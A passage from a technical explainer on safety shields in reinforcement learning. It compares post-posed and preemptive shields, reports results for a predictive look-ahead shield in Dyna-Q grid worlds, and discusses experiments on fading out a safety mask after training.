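The agent that trained under the shield had a cost 39% below that of the agent with random replacement. The best replacement rule closed only about an eighth of this gap, and it intervened more often than any other. A replacement rule chooses the car's action only in the steps where the shield intervenes, and in all other steps the car still follows a policy it learned without a shield.

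That probably also explains why the agent's own Q-values were no better than a random choice. The agent learned them without a shield, so they measure how well it could do if unsafe actions were still allowed afterwards.

"Pre" and "post" in Brorholt's sense differ in training phase as well as in placement. To isolate the effect of placement, the experiment would need a third agent that trains under a post-posed shield from the start. By the convergence argument, such an agent can reach the same lowest cost as the masked one, so the 39% figure is little evidence about the effect of placement. It is a good reason to switch on the shield before training, whether the shield is preemptive or post-posed.

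### Choosing replacements by looking ahead

Sometimes the engineer has no choice, because the environment changes after training has finished. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* addresses this case with a post-posed shield that plans several steps ahead. Dyna-Q is a version of Q-learning that also learns a model of the environment and uses it to generate simulated experience. The shield uses the same model at each step:

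1. It checks whether the agent's greedy policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If so, the agent simply follows it.
2. If not, the program copies the Q-values for all the cells the agent could reach within N + 1 steps.
3. It simulates moves among these cells. An ordinary shield corrects any unsafe simulated move, and the program updates the copied Q-values with the results.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest value in the copy, or occasionally a random one. The ordinary shield checks this action too before the agent moves.

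The original Q-table does not change. An obstacle may be temporary, and a permanent update could leave the agent avoiding a path that has since become free.

The test used the two small grid worlds described earlier, one with a blocked path and one with a gate that opens at the third step. This table divides the number of steps the robot took by the smallest possible number:

| Method | Blocked path | Closed gate |
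|---|---|---|
| fixed fallback ("stop") | never arrives | 1.00 |
| look-ahead, N = 0 | never arrives | 1.07 |
| look-ahead, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| look-ahead, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Dyna-Q, retrained in the new grid | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The fallback is perfect at the gate only because of when the gate happens to open. If it opened at step 7 or later, the robot should walk around instead of waiting. With N = 0, the robot at the blocked path moves away from the obstacle but then comes back, because the old Q-values still lead towards it. One more step of planning is enough to find the way around. The small remaining losses come mainly from occasional random actions, which are meant to help the robot escape loops.

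A preemptive shield alone would probably not solve the problem of the blocked path. It would mask the move into the obstacle, and the robot would take its next-best action. If that led to a neighbouring cell, the robot could move straight back, because its Q-values would be unchanged. The robot needs new information about the value of its safe actions, which neither a preemptive nor a post-posed shield provides.

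Here, better replacements recovered nearly all of the lost performance, but in cruise control they recovered little. Two differences are that the predictive shield can take over before the agent reaches the danger and revise its plan over several steps, and that these grids have at most 49 cells. Even at this size, planning took noticeable time. Each step in the blocked grid needed about 1.2 seconds with N = 1 and 1.8 seconds with N = 2.

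The method also does not guarantee good paths around obstacles that move freely. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, it could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, which is more than half of each grid.

### Switching the shield off

An engineer may want to remove the shield after training, perhaps because it is too cautious or because a policy is easier to verify alone. Neither preemptive nor post-posed shielding prepares the agent for this, as the results for masked agents in Craftax and the shielded robot team showed. A masked agent has never tried the forbidden actions, and an agent trained behind a post-posed shield has seen only the outcomes of the actions the shield substituted for them.

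Carr and colleagues tested two ways of removing a mask. Their agents learned with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, and had the mask for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. Then the mask either disappeared at once or faded out. In the second case, the program applied it at each step with a probability p, which it gradually lowered from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation out of 5,000, averaged over the six tasks:

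| Shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| always on | 0 | 0 |
| switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| faded out | 27 | 5 |

All 1,867 violations in the third row must have happened in the 4,000 episodes after the switch, so the agent failed in almost half of them. It did keep some of what it had learned under the mask, since its violation rate after training was about 10%, compared with 20% for agents that never had a shield.

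Fading out the mask worked far better. While p is high, the agent can only occasionally take a forbidden action. When it does, it receives the penalty and can learn to take that action less often before the mask is applied even less frequently. The agent also earned about as much reward as one that kept its shield throughout.

But with this method, the agent learns safety by committing violations. The 27 failures during training may be acceptable in a simulator, or where the shield forbids things that are merely undesirable, but not where each one could injure somebody. The final rate was still 5 violations in 5,000 episodes, while the shield allowed none.

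Carr and colleagues did not repeat the test with a post-posed shield. An engineer could fade one out in the same way, by letting through a gradually increasing share of unsafe proposals. A post-posed shield's intervention rate also gives some warning of what removing it would do. In the quadrotor benchmark, the shield still changed about half of the actions proposed by trained SAC agents with projection, so those agents depended on it. For discrete PPO agents trained with random replacement and a penalty, the intervention rate rounded to zero.

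Even a rate of zero does not show that the agent is safe without its shield, because the engineer measured it while the shield was keeping the agent in familiar states. Without the shield, a single unsafe action can take the agent out of the winning region and into situations it never encountered in training.
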